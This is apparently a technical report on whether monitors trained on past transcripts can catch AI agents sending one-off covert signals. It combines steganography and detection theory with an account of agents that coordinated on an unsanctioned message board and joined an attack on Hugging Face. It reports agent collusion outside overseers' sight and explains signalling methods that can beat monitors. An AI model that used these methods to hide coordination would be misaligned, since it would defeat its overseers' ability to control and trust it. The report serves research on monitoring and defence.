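# Detecting one-off covert signals with monitors trained on past transcripts

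## The problem of a signal used only once

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described the prisoners' problem, a thought experiment about hidden communication. Two accomplices in a crime are held in cells far apart. They can write to each other only through a warden, who reads every letter and delivers it only if he can understand its contents and they look innocent. The arrangement also serves the warden, who hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they must communicate secretly in letters he reads in full.

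In a textbook example, the prisoners agree before their arrest that a sentence with an even number of words stands for 0 and a sentence with an odd number stands for 1. "My sister will visit you on Sunday" has seven words and sends a 1. "My sister will visit on Sunday" has six and sends a 0. Both sentences give the same news, which may well be true. The hidden message depends on a private rule that sender and receiver share, here called the convention. Guessing the rule would not help a warden much, because every honest sentence also has an even or an odd number of words. He could read a bit from every letter in the prison without knowing which bits were intended.

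*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to arms control. Planners working on a nuclear test ban wanted messages that the receiver could trust as genuine and that the party hosting the channel could still read in full, to check that they held only the agreed data. Simmons noticed that such a system could also carry hidden information. In the simplest version, the sender has two secret keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same approved text under the host's key. The host sees only the text it expected, but the receiver can work out which key the sender used, and that choice carries one bit. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because it sits in the open, yet detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher. The paper also describes digital signature schemes in which the hidden channel carries as much information as the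 open one.

### From prisoners to software agents

Computer scientists have worried about programs leaking information since Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" in 1973. The prisoners' problem now has a more literal counterpart in the software agents that companies deploy. These are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks by writing messages and issuing commands. The operator keeps a transcript of what each agent wrote and did. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) models this setting as a network of agents whose channels work like a shared message log. Its monitor, which takes the warden's place, is a person, a program or a combination of the two that watches for unwanted behaviour. The paper defines secret collusion as agents coordinating against the system's rules through hidden channels that look innocuous.

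Motwani and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why agents might hide their collusion. Suppose a group of agents earns 10 points for honest work, gains 3 more by colluding, and loses 5 if caught. Honest agents then score 10, open colluders 8 and secret colluders 13. With a smaller penalty, open collusion might score higher than honesty, but secret collusion would still score highest because it brings the same gain without the penalty. Monitoring that catches only open collusion therefore doesn't reduce the reward for secret collusion. The agents need not intend to deceive, since training towards a badly specified goal could produce the same behaviour.

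Motwani and colleagues also distinguish monitors by their access. Some passive monitors read only the messages, while others can also read each agent's internal state and simulate what the agent would do. Active monitors can also insert messages of their own or alter the agents' states. The difference matters because covert coordination may escape passive monitoring completely, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) helps explain why. In computer security, a system leaks nothing about a secret exactly when its outputs have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. Checking this requires outputs paired with the secrets behind them, and a monitor that sees only messages does not have those pairs. A warden who counts the words in every letter cannot tell whether the count varies with the night the prisoners have in mind,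 because he does not know which night that is.

### Monitors and their errors

Four kinds of monitor are common in work on this problem. A classifier trained on past transcripts labelled as collusive or honest scores new text by its resemblance to each group. A detector of unusual text needs no examples of collusion. It estimates the cover distribution, which is how likely honest agents would be to write each possible message in that situation, and flags unlikely messages. A language model acting as judge reads the transcript, usually with written instructions about what to look for, and gives a verdict or a suspicion score. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal numerical state instead of its text, so it belongs to the better-informed class of passive monitor.

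All four sometimes miss real signals and sometimes flag episodes that contain none. The counts below describe an imaginary monitor that has judged 1,000 episodes, 20 of which contained a real signal.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of real signals that the monitor flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, only 15 of the 64 alarms are real, because honest episodes are so much more common than signals that 5% of them outnumber all the signals.

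Recall and the false-alarm rate both depend on the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers who want a figure that does not depend on this threshold often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen signal a higher score than a randomly chosen honest message. Suppose two signals score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest messages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The signal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

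Each of these figures depends on both the monitor and the test cases, including how somebody made the positive ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called NARCBench, activation probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on collusion schemes of the kind they had trained on, but did substantially worse when the schemes or circumstances changed. The survey treats this as confirmation that no fixed detector can close the gap. Results from one family of probes on one benchmark can't establish that, but the drop is reason enough to ask which signals were used to produce any reported score.

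### What "new" can mean

People who say that a monitor has caught, or missed, a "new" signal may have quite different situations in mind.

In the easiest case, agents use a familiar convention to send a new message. Suppose earlier colluding agents spelled out words with the first letters of their sentences, and the monitor's training data contains hundreds of examples. If two agents later use the same trick to spell a word that no one has spelled this way before, a monitor that has learned to look at first letters has a good chance of catching them. High scores on familiar schemes are mostly evidence of how well a monitor handles this case.

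A convention that appears nowhere in the training data can still be detected if the agents keep using it. For example, two trading agents might agree that a remark about rain means "sell". The first such remark looks like small talk, but by the two-hundredth, anyone who compares the messages with the trades can see that sales follow remarks about rain far more often than chance would explain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes an auditing method, Colosseum, that looks for this kind of pattern by searching for statistical dependencies between agents' behaviour over time. The survey also describes collusion through statements that are each true and harmless, with the signal carried by their sequence. A detector looking for doctored text would miss this, but an audit of behaviour over a longer period would at least have data to work with.

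Finally, suppose the agents use the rain convention on a single Tuesday and then drop it. The record now contains one remark about rain and one sale, and honest agents also mention the weather and make sales. The monitor has no earlier use of the convention to learn from and will get no later one to compare. Even if the agents fully confessed and the operator added the labeled transcript to the training data, the monitor would learn a convention that nobody is going to use again. This is the one-off signal, a hidden signal whose convention is used for only one message, and it is the subject from here on.

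Only the convention is used once, and the general method may be well known. If two agents hide messages by a published technique but use a new secret key for each one, even a monitor designed around that technique lacks the rule that gives a particular message its meaning, because the key is part of the rule. Motwani and colleagues discuss schemes of this type that rely on a one-time pad, a shared random key that the agents use once and discard. Under the right conditions, a single such message is provably undetectable to a reader who lacks the key.

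A monitor trained on past transcripts might still catch a clumsy one-off signal, either because it shares a side effect with older signals (such as a stilted phrase or a telling internal state) or because the message is odd for the situation. How often this happens is partly a matter for experiment. One-off signals matter even though a single use carries little information, since one bit can be enough to convey "sell" or "tonight". *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cites work showing that a small capacity need not mean small harm if the agents choose the right fact to transmit.

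### Hidden signals and unwatched channels

Agents can also escape notice by talking openly in a place that no monitor covers. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI model evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The posts were terse and full of abbreviations but undisguised. Agents signed them with handles and marked them as questions, answers or offers so consistently that simple text searches could sort about 93% of the board's entries by type.

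This was a failure of coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident and tuned the monitors in its retrospective reviews to the behaviour it had found. It is still plausible, because the agents' messages and reasoning were available to read. Developers can fix an unwatched channel by monitoring it or closing it. Neither step helps against a one-off signal in a channel that a monitor already reads, where the monitor must determine whether the message has a hidden meaning.

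"Unwatched" needs some qualification even here. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that a security alert on June 27 led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the company's package server as an improvised message board, and that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

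## What a signal needs: free choice in the text and a shared convention

The prisoners' word-counting code works because an honest prisoner might have written either sentence, so the sender can choose between them without looking odd. The receiver must also know that the number of words matters. The sender would have nothing to choose on a printed form with a single permitted sentence, and the receiver would learn nothing from the choice if the two had not agreed to count words. Every hidden signal needs both a free choice and a shared convention, even a signal that the agents use only once.

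### Entropy and redundancy

Free choice has a standard measure, entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If a writer picks among possible messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose an agent reports the end of a task with "Done" half the time, and "Finished" and "Complete" a quarter of the time each. The entropy of its report is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, or 1.5 bits. If the agent always wrote "Done", the entropy would be zero. If it used all three words equally often, the entropy would reach its maximum for three options, about 1.58 bits. Entropy therefore depends on the cover distribution, not just on the number of possible messages.

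Redundancy is the gap between actual and maximum entropy, as a share of the maximum. Shannon estimated the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, counting only patterns spanning about eight letters or fewer. By that estimate, the structure of the language determines half of what people write, and they choose the rest freely.

Shannon revised his 1948 estimate of the redundancy of English after a guessing experiment, which he described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. From tests in which the subject already knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English lies between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 if all letters were equally likely.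 His round figures were one bit per letter and 75% redundancy. The estimate changed because the subject could use more context than the 1948 estimate had taken into account.

Language models can play the same game with far more context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models on text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. Predictions kept improving slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tried. A monitor that reads one message without the earlier conversation will therefore treat some words as free choices when that conversation had nearly determined them. These estimates are also upper limits on the writer's freedom, because some of a predictor's errors come from its own limitations.

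Redundancy helps a monitor because spelling and grammar rule out most strings of letters, so a message that breaks the rules stands out. Shannon observed that in a language with no redundancy, any sequence of letters would be a reasonable text. No message in such a language could look odd. A completely redundant language would have only one possible text, which would leave no room for a signal. English lies between these extremes and gives writers more choice at some points than at others. When Shannon's subject guessed a text letter by letter, most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch. A sender can signal without breaking the rules of English by choosing among several ordinary ways to say the same thing instead of misspelling words.

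### Wording, meaning and timing

Shannon also showed that entropy adds up across successive choices. The entropy of two choices together equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second for someone who knows the first. If each text has one definite meaning, this gives

H(message) = H(meaning) + H(wording given meaning)

An agent also chooses when to write and what else to do, so its full behaviour has another term:

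H(behaviour) = H(timing and actions) + H(meaning given timing and actions) + H(wording given all of these)

For example, a warehouse agent might send one report a day. It writes in the morning or the afternoon with equal probability, which gives 1 bit of entropy. It mentions one of four equally likely true facts about the stock, which adds 2 bits, and phrases that fact in one of eight equally likely ways, which adds 3 more. Its behaviour therefore has 6 bits of entropy, or 64 equally likely combinations.

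The prisoners' word count is a wording code, a signal carried by how something is said. The two trading agents for whom a remark about rain means "sell" use a meaning code, a signal carried by the choice of what to mention. In the warehouse report, a wording code would use the 3 bits of phrasing and a meaning code would use the 2 bits of facts. Sending the report in the afternoon could also be a signal, even if its text never varied. A defensive program that rewrites every report in a standard style can remove the choice of wording, but it leaves the choice of facts and the choice of when to send the report.

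Measuring these parts in real text is harder. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes an existing method, semantic entropy, in which researchers sample many answers to one prompt, group the answers that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. This estimates the meaning term, and subtracting it from the total would leave the wording term. The result depends on how finely the researchers divide the groups. "On Sunday" and "at the weekend" might count as one meaning or two, and a convention could depend on that difference.

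There is some evidence that much of the freedom in longer texts comes from their content. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to measure the entropy of 925 Reddit stories. It was about 3.7 bits per token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), which is consistent with Shannon's one bit per letter. They then had language models divide each story into a few coherent passages and keep dividing those until they reached single tokens. The passage sizes resembled those from a random process that splits each passage into at most four parts. That process has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per token, close to that of the stories.

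Zhong and colleagues infer that the organisation of meaning may account for much of the entropy of text. The match between the two totals is suggestive, but it does not separate the entropy due to meaning from the entropy due to wording. A tree of passage sizes contains no words, so it cannot show how much freedom a writer still has after deciding what to say.

### How much choice language models leave

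Human-written stories allow more free choice than most agents' output, because companies tune the models behind most agents to follow instructions, which makes their output more predictable. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuning typically cut it by a factor of two to five. On science and mathematics exam questions, the branching factor of six models ranged from 1.23 to 1.35, or about 0.3 to 0.4 bits per token.

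Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared several kinds of writing. They took three small open models and sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned versions, converted to bits per token.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
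| Mathematics | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Sentence completion | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Stories | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.15 |

The figures include the choice of when to stop, which the prisoners also had. The gap between tasks is even larger for whole responses. Gemma's coding answers had about 23 bits of entropy each, while its stories had nearly 1,300. The numbers may differ for larger commercial models.

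Suppose an agent writes a 50-token message with half a bit of free wording per token. That rate is within the table's range for mathematics, although those figures also count choices of meaning. The message then has 25 bits of free wording, equivalent to a choice among about 34 million equally likely phrasings. A signal to act or to wait needs one bit. Even at Gemma's rate for code, 50 tokens would have nearly three bits. Tuning considerably reduces the room for long hidden messages, but it would have to reduce it much more to leave no room for a short one.

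This freedom varies across a message. Scheibner and colleagues found that as context grows, a growing share of a model's tokens becomes almost certain, so the remaining choice is concentrated in the others. Freedom also rises when something unexpected happens. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a report from the environment. The models had more plausible next tokens when the report described an event that upset the plan than when it described progress as expected. Honest messages would thus be hardest for a monitor to predict just after a surprise, which is also when colluding agents might have most reason to coordinate.

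Tuning may change the kind of freedom a model has as well as the amount. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, responses differed more in meaning when entropy per token was higher, and this relationship was almost three times as steep in the tuned models. This suggests that the choice left in a tuned model is more about content and less about phrasing. If so, rewording would remove a smaller share of it than we would expect from the totals. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure the shares for content and phrasing in bits.

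### The limit on hidden capacity

Entropy also limits how much a sender can hide. Ryabko and Ryabko (2011), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, consider hidden messages that leave the cover distribution unchanged, so that nobody can detect them by comparing the texts with honest ones. The capacity of such a system cannot exceed the entropy of the cover. A receiver has to work out the hidden message from the text and the convention, so different hidden messages need different texts. The hidden messages can therefore have no more entropy than the texts, which have the same entropy as honest texts. A sender who wants to transmit more must write some texts more often than honest agents would, or write texts they never would.

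The limit applies to averages, so a low figure does not rule out a rare signal. An honest agent that replies "Done" 99 times in 100 and "All done" once has only 0.08 bits of choice per reply, far too little to send the result of a coin toss each time. But a signal needed in only one reply in 100 also has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the agent saved "All done" for those occasions, both replies would be as frequent as before.

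The earlier *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, by Ryabko and Ryabko, shows that a system can get close to the limit when the items in the cover are independent of one another. The later paper extends the result to sources in which each item depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Human language fits neither description. Ryabko and Ryabko also prove that some high-entropy sources are so irregular that only an enormously complex system could hide much in them without changing their statistics, and they think natural language is probably such a source. This obstacle is smaller for agents built on language models, because a model calculates the probabilities of its own next tokens.

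The obstacle hardly matters for a one-off signal. Ryabko and Ryabko note that two parties need only agree in advance on two innocent texts, one for each value of a single bit. Longer messages would require an impossibly large stock of texts, and repeated use would reveal the scheme because the same few texts would keep appearing. Ryabko and Ryabko suggest that the scheme may be impossible to detect reliably if the parties use it only once.

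### Where a convention can come from

Two agents can come to share a convention in several ways. Each calls for different knowledge on the monitor's part.

The most studied source of a shared convention is a secret key, a random number that both agents hold and that fixes how to read the message. A monitor would need the same key, and it cannot get the key from past transcripts if each message uses a new one. Even a monitor that knows the decoding rule may fail to detect a message. In the systems of Ryabko and Ryabko, the rule is public and anyone can extract the hidden bits. But if the sender first encrypts the message so that it looks like random bits, an observer who extracts it still cannot tell whether it is a message or noise.

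A more ordinary source of a shared convention is a private instruction. Someone tells both agents that a remark about rain means "sell", perhaps in the standing instructions each agent receives before it starts work. To check for such a rule, a monitor would need access to everything both agents were told, including anything that reached them outside the channel it watches. An operator who writes all the instructions can easily check them, but this is harder when the agents also read emails or web pages from outsiders, any of which could contain the rule.

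Agents can also draw on shared history. If two agents once handled an order for Lisbon that fell through, a later mention of Lisbon could mean "cancel" to both and nothing to anyone else. The monitor would need a record of that episode, which a company with complete transcripts might well have. It would also need to know that this episode was relevant. Two agents that have worked together for months share thousands of episodes, and the log does not show which one they will use.

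Identical models are a less familiar possibility. Shannon described a version of this in a 1951 thought experiment. A subject guesses a passage letter by letter, and a dash replaces each letter guessed correctly. The subject's identical twin could restore the original, even though most of its information appears to be lost, because the twin would make the same guesses at the same points and each dash would confirm a guess. Shannon specified that the twin must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical", a condition that copies of a computer program can meet but people cannot.

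Shannon's reasoning about compression also applies to two agents that run on the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Given the same input and settings, they can make the same choice without having discussed it. Shannon's twins had to see the same preceding text, and likewise two copies with different instructions or memories may make different choices. Shannon pointed out that a complete list of the subject's guesses could replace the twin. Similarly, a monitor with a copy of the weights and the agents' full context could in principle reproduce their choices, but it would still have to work out which question both agents had, in effect, answered.

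Finally, two parties may share a convention without any contact if one option seems obvious to both. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, now called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only advantage of either answer is that each person expects the other to think of it.

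Focal points have two weaknesses as hidden signals. First, Schelling's subjects knew that they had a problem to solve and what kind of answer it called for, whereas the receiver of a covert message has to realise that there is a signal, find the feature that carries it and interpret it correctly. Each of those steps would need an obvious answer. Second, a monitor with the same general knowledge as the agents could list the likeliest focal points and look for them. If the option were obvious only to parties with a particular past or a particular set of weights, the monitor would lose that advantage and would need the same records or the same model.

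### The Verlaine broadcasts

A case from the Second World War shows how an eavesdropper can learn a convention. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the BBC broadcast the opening lines of Paul Verlaine's poem "Chanson d'automne" as a signal to the French Resistance. The National Cryptologic Foundation's "On This Date in History" calendar (2024) calls it perhaps the most famous example of a jargon code, in which ordinary words have a meaning agreed in advance. This report classes it as a meaning code. According to the calendar, the German Fifteenth Army intercepted the first lines on 1 June and recognised them, but higher headquarters ignored the warning.

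The Spectator Australia, drawing partly on Cornelius Ryan's 1959 book *The Longest Day*, reports that Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, then head of German military intelligence, explained the Verlaine lines to the Fifteenth Army's intelligence officer, Hellmuth Meyer, in January 1944. Meyer's radio crew was therefore listening for a phrase he had understood for months. The continuation of the verse was to mean that the invasion would begin within 48 hours. However Canaris had found out, Meyer learned the convention from him and then matched the broadcast against it. Meyer could not have worked out what these lines meant by studying Verlaine or earlier BBC messages.

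Accounts differ on what happened next. AASSDN, an association of French secret-service veterans, dates the first broadcasts to May and describes a German alert that Field Marshal von Rundstedt lifted when nothing had happened by the end of the month. It says the Germans intercepted the second part on the evening of 5 June, hours before the landings. The military-interest website We Are The Mighty says the lines ordered a single Resistance cell to prepare for and carry out railway sabotage, and that German listeners read too much into them. If so, Meyer knew the convention only approximately, but well enough to identify the right week. The accounts agree that German intelligence knew before the landings that the lines were significant.

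Meyer's task was also easier than that of a monitor looking for a one-off signal in ordinary messages. The BBC regularly read out strange phrases for listeners in occupied France, and everyone understood that they were coded, so German intelligence had to find out what a phrase meant, but not whether a line of poetry in a news service was a signal.

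## How much one message can reveal, and what repetition adds

A monitor that reads one ordinary message has to decide whether an honest agent wrote it or an agent used it to send a signal. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. The theory of such tests gives limits on how well any monitor can do, whether a person, a trained classifier or a language model, because the limits depend only on how often each message would occur in the two cases.

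Let P(x) be the probability that an honest agent would write message x in a given situation, and Q(x) the probability that a signalling agent would. P is called the cover distribution. The likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), is how many times as likely a signalling agent is to write x as an honest agent is.

Suppose an agent ends 70% of its honest reports with "Thanks" and 30% with "Regards". It then agrees with another agent to use the sign-off to send one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so half of its signalling reports end with each sign-off. The likelihood ratio of signalling to honest reporting is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for "Regards" and 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, for "Thanks".

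### The best recall a monitor can have

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that, for such a choice, no test has higher recall than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-alarm rate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as a starting point for detecting groups of colluding agents. To apply it, a monitor ranks the possible messages by likelihood ratio and flags them from the top down until it reaches the allowed false-alarm rate. If flagging all of the last group of messages would exceed that rate, the monitor flags a random share of the group.

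With an allowance of 1%, a monitor that looks only at the sign-off gets its highest recall by flagging only reports that end with "Regards". These make up 30% of honest reports, so it can flag one in 30 of them. Half of the signalling reports end with "Regards", and the monitor flags one in 30 of those too, so its recall is 0.5/30, or 1.67%.

Two general limits follow from the definitions. The difference between recall and the false-alarm rate is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the messages that the monitor flags. This sum is largest when the monitor flags exactly the messages for which Q(x) is greater than P(x), and its value is then the total variation distance between the two distributions. Hence

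recall ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

For the sign-off code, the distance is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022) give the same limit in terms of errors in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*. For any system that hides messages inside innocent-looking material (steganography), the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss rates is 1 minus the distance. Here that sum is 0.8, compared with 1 for a monitor that guesses.

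The other limit comes from the likelihood ratio. Since Q(x) equals P(x) times the ratio, a flagged message can add no more to recall than its share of false alarms multiplied by the largest ratio:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate × largest likelihood ratio

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the distance limits recall to 21%, but the likelihood ratio limits it to 1.67%. To get the full benefit of the distance, the monitor would have to flag every report that ends with "Regards", which would catch half of the signals but also flag 30% of the honest reports. The sign-off's AUROC of 0.6 is clearly better than guessing, but it gives little idea of how poorly the monitor does when false alarms have to be rare.

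The likelihood-ratio limit also gives a quick check on ambitious claims. A monitor can catch half of all signals while flagging 1% of honest messages only if some messages are at least 50 times as probable from a signaling agent as from an honest one. If it flags 0.1% of honest messages, the factor is 500. Ratios this high are possible when signals take a form that honest agents rarely use, and the ratio is infinite for a message that honest agents never write.

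Even a monitor given the convention may not get a ratio that high. Since Q(x) cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio of a message cannot exceed 1/P(x), so the convention helps the monitor less when the chosen remark is more common in honest messages. If honest trading agents mention rain in 2% of their messages, a remark about rain is at most 50 times more probable from an agent that uses it to mean "sell". To catch every such signal, a monitor given this rule must also flag 2% of honest messages.

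### Cachin's definition and a weaker one

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of secure hiding that uses relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all messages of P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Cachin's standard uses the relative entropy between the distributions of honest messages and signal-carrying messages. This is the average evidence an honest message gives that it carries no signal. A hiding system meets the standard at level ε if the relative entropy is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, which requires the two distributions to be identical.

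Relative entropy limits detection because no processing of a message can increase it. As Ker (2010) explains in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a detector reduces whatever it reads to a yes or a no, so the relative entropy between its answers in the two cases cannot exceed the relative entropy between the messages. If a is the false-alarm rate and r is the recall, then

a log(a/r) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − r)] ≤ D(P‖Q)

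For the sign-off code, the relative entropy is about 0.12 bits. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm could have recall of at most 1 − 2^(−0.12), or about 8%. Its actual recall would be zero because honest agents use both sign-offs, so the limit can be loose. A standard inequality that El-Arsh and colleagues also use limits the total variation distance to at most the square root of half the relative entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Here that limit is 0.203, close to the true distance of 0.2. Relative entropy is useful mainly because it adds up across independent messages, which makes it easy to calculate the effect of using a code many times.

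Cachin's limits hold even for an observer with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proposed a weaker definition that considers only observers with bounded computing power. The 2009 journal version by Hopper and colleagues describes this definition as a game. A warden sends requests to a hidden source, which either conceals messages in its replies or writes honest text of the same length. The warden knows the hiding method, can consult the cover distribution and chooses the text to conceal, but does not know the secret key.

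At the end of the game, the warden guesses whether the source was hiding messages. Its advantage is the probability that it guesses "hidden messages" when there are some minus the probability that it does so when there are none, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. A system is secure at a given level if no warden can exceed a small advantage within set limits on running time, the number of requests and the amount of hidden text.

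The two definitions can classify the same messages differently. If two agents derive all their conventions from one 128-bit key, an observer with unlimited time could try every possible key and look for one that turns their messages into sensible text. Over a long enough correspondence, the messages would therefore differ statistically from honest ones. A real monitor could not use that difference, because it could not search 2^128 keys. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, covers a more extreme case, in which two parties have never met or exchanged a secret. Under suitable assumptions, they can hide their communication from an observer with limited computing power, though not from an unlimited one.

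Hopper and colleagues also show that a sender must be able to draw samples from the honest distribution. Their security proofs assume that it can do this perfectly, with each draw independent of the others. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer might not manage this and that a real warden would exploit the failure. The "documents" in their definition can include actions or the length of a pause, as well as text.

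### An unknown convention

The sign-off example gave the monitor the convention. With a one-off signal, the monitor knows at most which conventions the agents might have chosen. Let w(k) be the probability that they choose convention k, and let Qₖ(x) be the probability of message x under that convention. The average of the signal distributions is

Q̄(x) = sum over all conventions of w(k) Qₖ(x)

Suppose this average is the same as the cover distribution. For example, honest agents might begin messages with "Hello", "Hi", "Good morning" or "Dear all", each a quarter of the time. Two colluding agents pick one of the four at random and agree that it means "act now". The signal is obvious to someone who knows which greeting they picked, but for anyone else each greeting has a probability of one quarter in a signalling message, exactly as in an honest one.

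A monitor that flags every "Hi" has a false-alarm rate of 25%. It catches every signal if the agents picked "Hi" and none if they picked another greeting, so its average recall is also 25%. The same happens with any other rule. Let f(x) be the probability that the monitor flags message x. Its recall for convention k is the sum over messages of f(x)Qₖ(x). Averaging over conventions and then changing the order of the sums gives

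average recall = sum over k of w(k) × [sum over x of f(x)Qₖ(x)]

= sum over x of f(x) × [sum over k of w(k)Qₖ(x)]

= sum over x of f(x)P(x)

= false-alarm rate

If the average of the message distributions under all possible conventions matches the cover distribution, then any monitor's average recall over those conventions equals its false-alarm rate. Even the most sophisticated monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches no more signals on average than one that flags 1% of messages at random. This holds regardless of how the monitor works or how much computing power it has. Hopper and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple system of their own. They show that replacing its keyed rule with a truly random one gives every message the same probability as in honest text.

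More training data does not change this unless it carries information about the convention. Suppose an operator trains a monitor on 10,000 correctly labelled past signals. Each pair of agents chose its convention independently with the same probabilities w(k), and the next pair will do the same. Training determines the rule f(x), but the derivation holds for every such rule. Even learning w(k) exactly from the labelled signals, or the cover distribution exactly from honest examples, would not help, because the average over conventions matches honest text.

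The result concerns an average, so a monitor can still do well against a particular convention by luck. The result also depends on what the monitor observes. If the monitor reads the sender's internal state or sees what the receiver does next, x has to include those observations, and the condition requires the average of the signal distributions to match honest behaviour in all of them jointly. Agents may be able to match the text of an honest message without matching everything else that happens when an honest agent writes it.

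### When the average does not match

Detection becomes possible on average when Q̄ differs from P. The two earlier limits then apply with Q̄ in place of Q. Average recall is at most the false-alarm rate plus the distance between Q̄ and P, and at most the false-alarm rate times the largest ratio Q̄(x)/P(x).

A monitor's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate when colluding agents favour some conventions over others. Suppose honest agents use 1,000 opening phrases equally often. Half of all colluding pairs pick their signal from ten phrases that seem especially natural as signals, and the other half pick evenly from all 1,000. A monitor that flags those ten phrases has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches every pair in the first half and 1% of pairs in the second, so its recall is 50.5%.

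This monitor can catch a convention that no earlier pair has used, if it is one of the ten. Past transcripts help because they contain information about how agents choose conventions. They would be less useful if the next agents ran on a different model or deliberately picked at random. They may also be misleading, because obvious conventions are probably overrepresented in the collusion that investigators have discovered.

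The other cause of a difference is that the signal distorts the cover. In the sign-off example, the agents needed equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but honest agents did not use the two sign-offs equally often. Swapping which sign-off stood for 0 would not have helped, since "Regards" would still have appeared half the time. To avoid this, a sender has to know how honest agents write. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, says perfect security is possible only when the sender knows the cover distribution. Nobody has a perfect statistical model of digital images, sound or video, so every practical scheme for hiding messages in them leaves some trace.

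The monitor also needs to know the cover distribution to recognise that trace. If an agent's task has changed, the agent may look odd even when its text matches honest text from last month. It may also look odd only because the monitor learned from last month's text. A small distortion in one message also gives little evidence. For example, the sign-off code shifts the frequency of "Regards" by 20 percentage points, but recall for that code is only 1.67%.

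### What a second use adds

Repetition can expose a convention even if nobody works out what it is. Suppose again that honest agents use 1,000 opening phrases equally often and independently of one another. Two colluding agents secretly pick one of these phrases at random and use it whenever they want to signal. A monitor that doesn't know their choice can't tell the first signal from an honest message, because they were equally likely to pick any phrase. But any two of their signals open with the same phrase, whereas two honest messages do so only one time in 1,000.

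A monitor that raises an alarm when the two messages match has a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The total variation distance between signals and honest text rises from zero for one message to 0.999 for two. The monitor works without being given the phrase or its meaning in advance.

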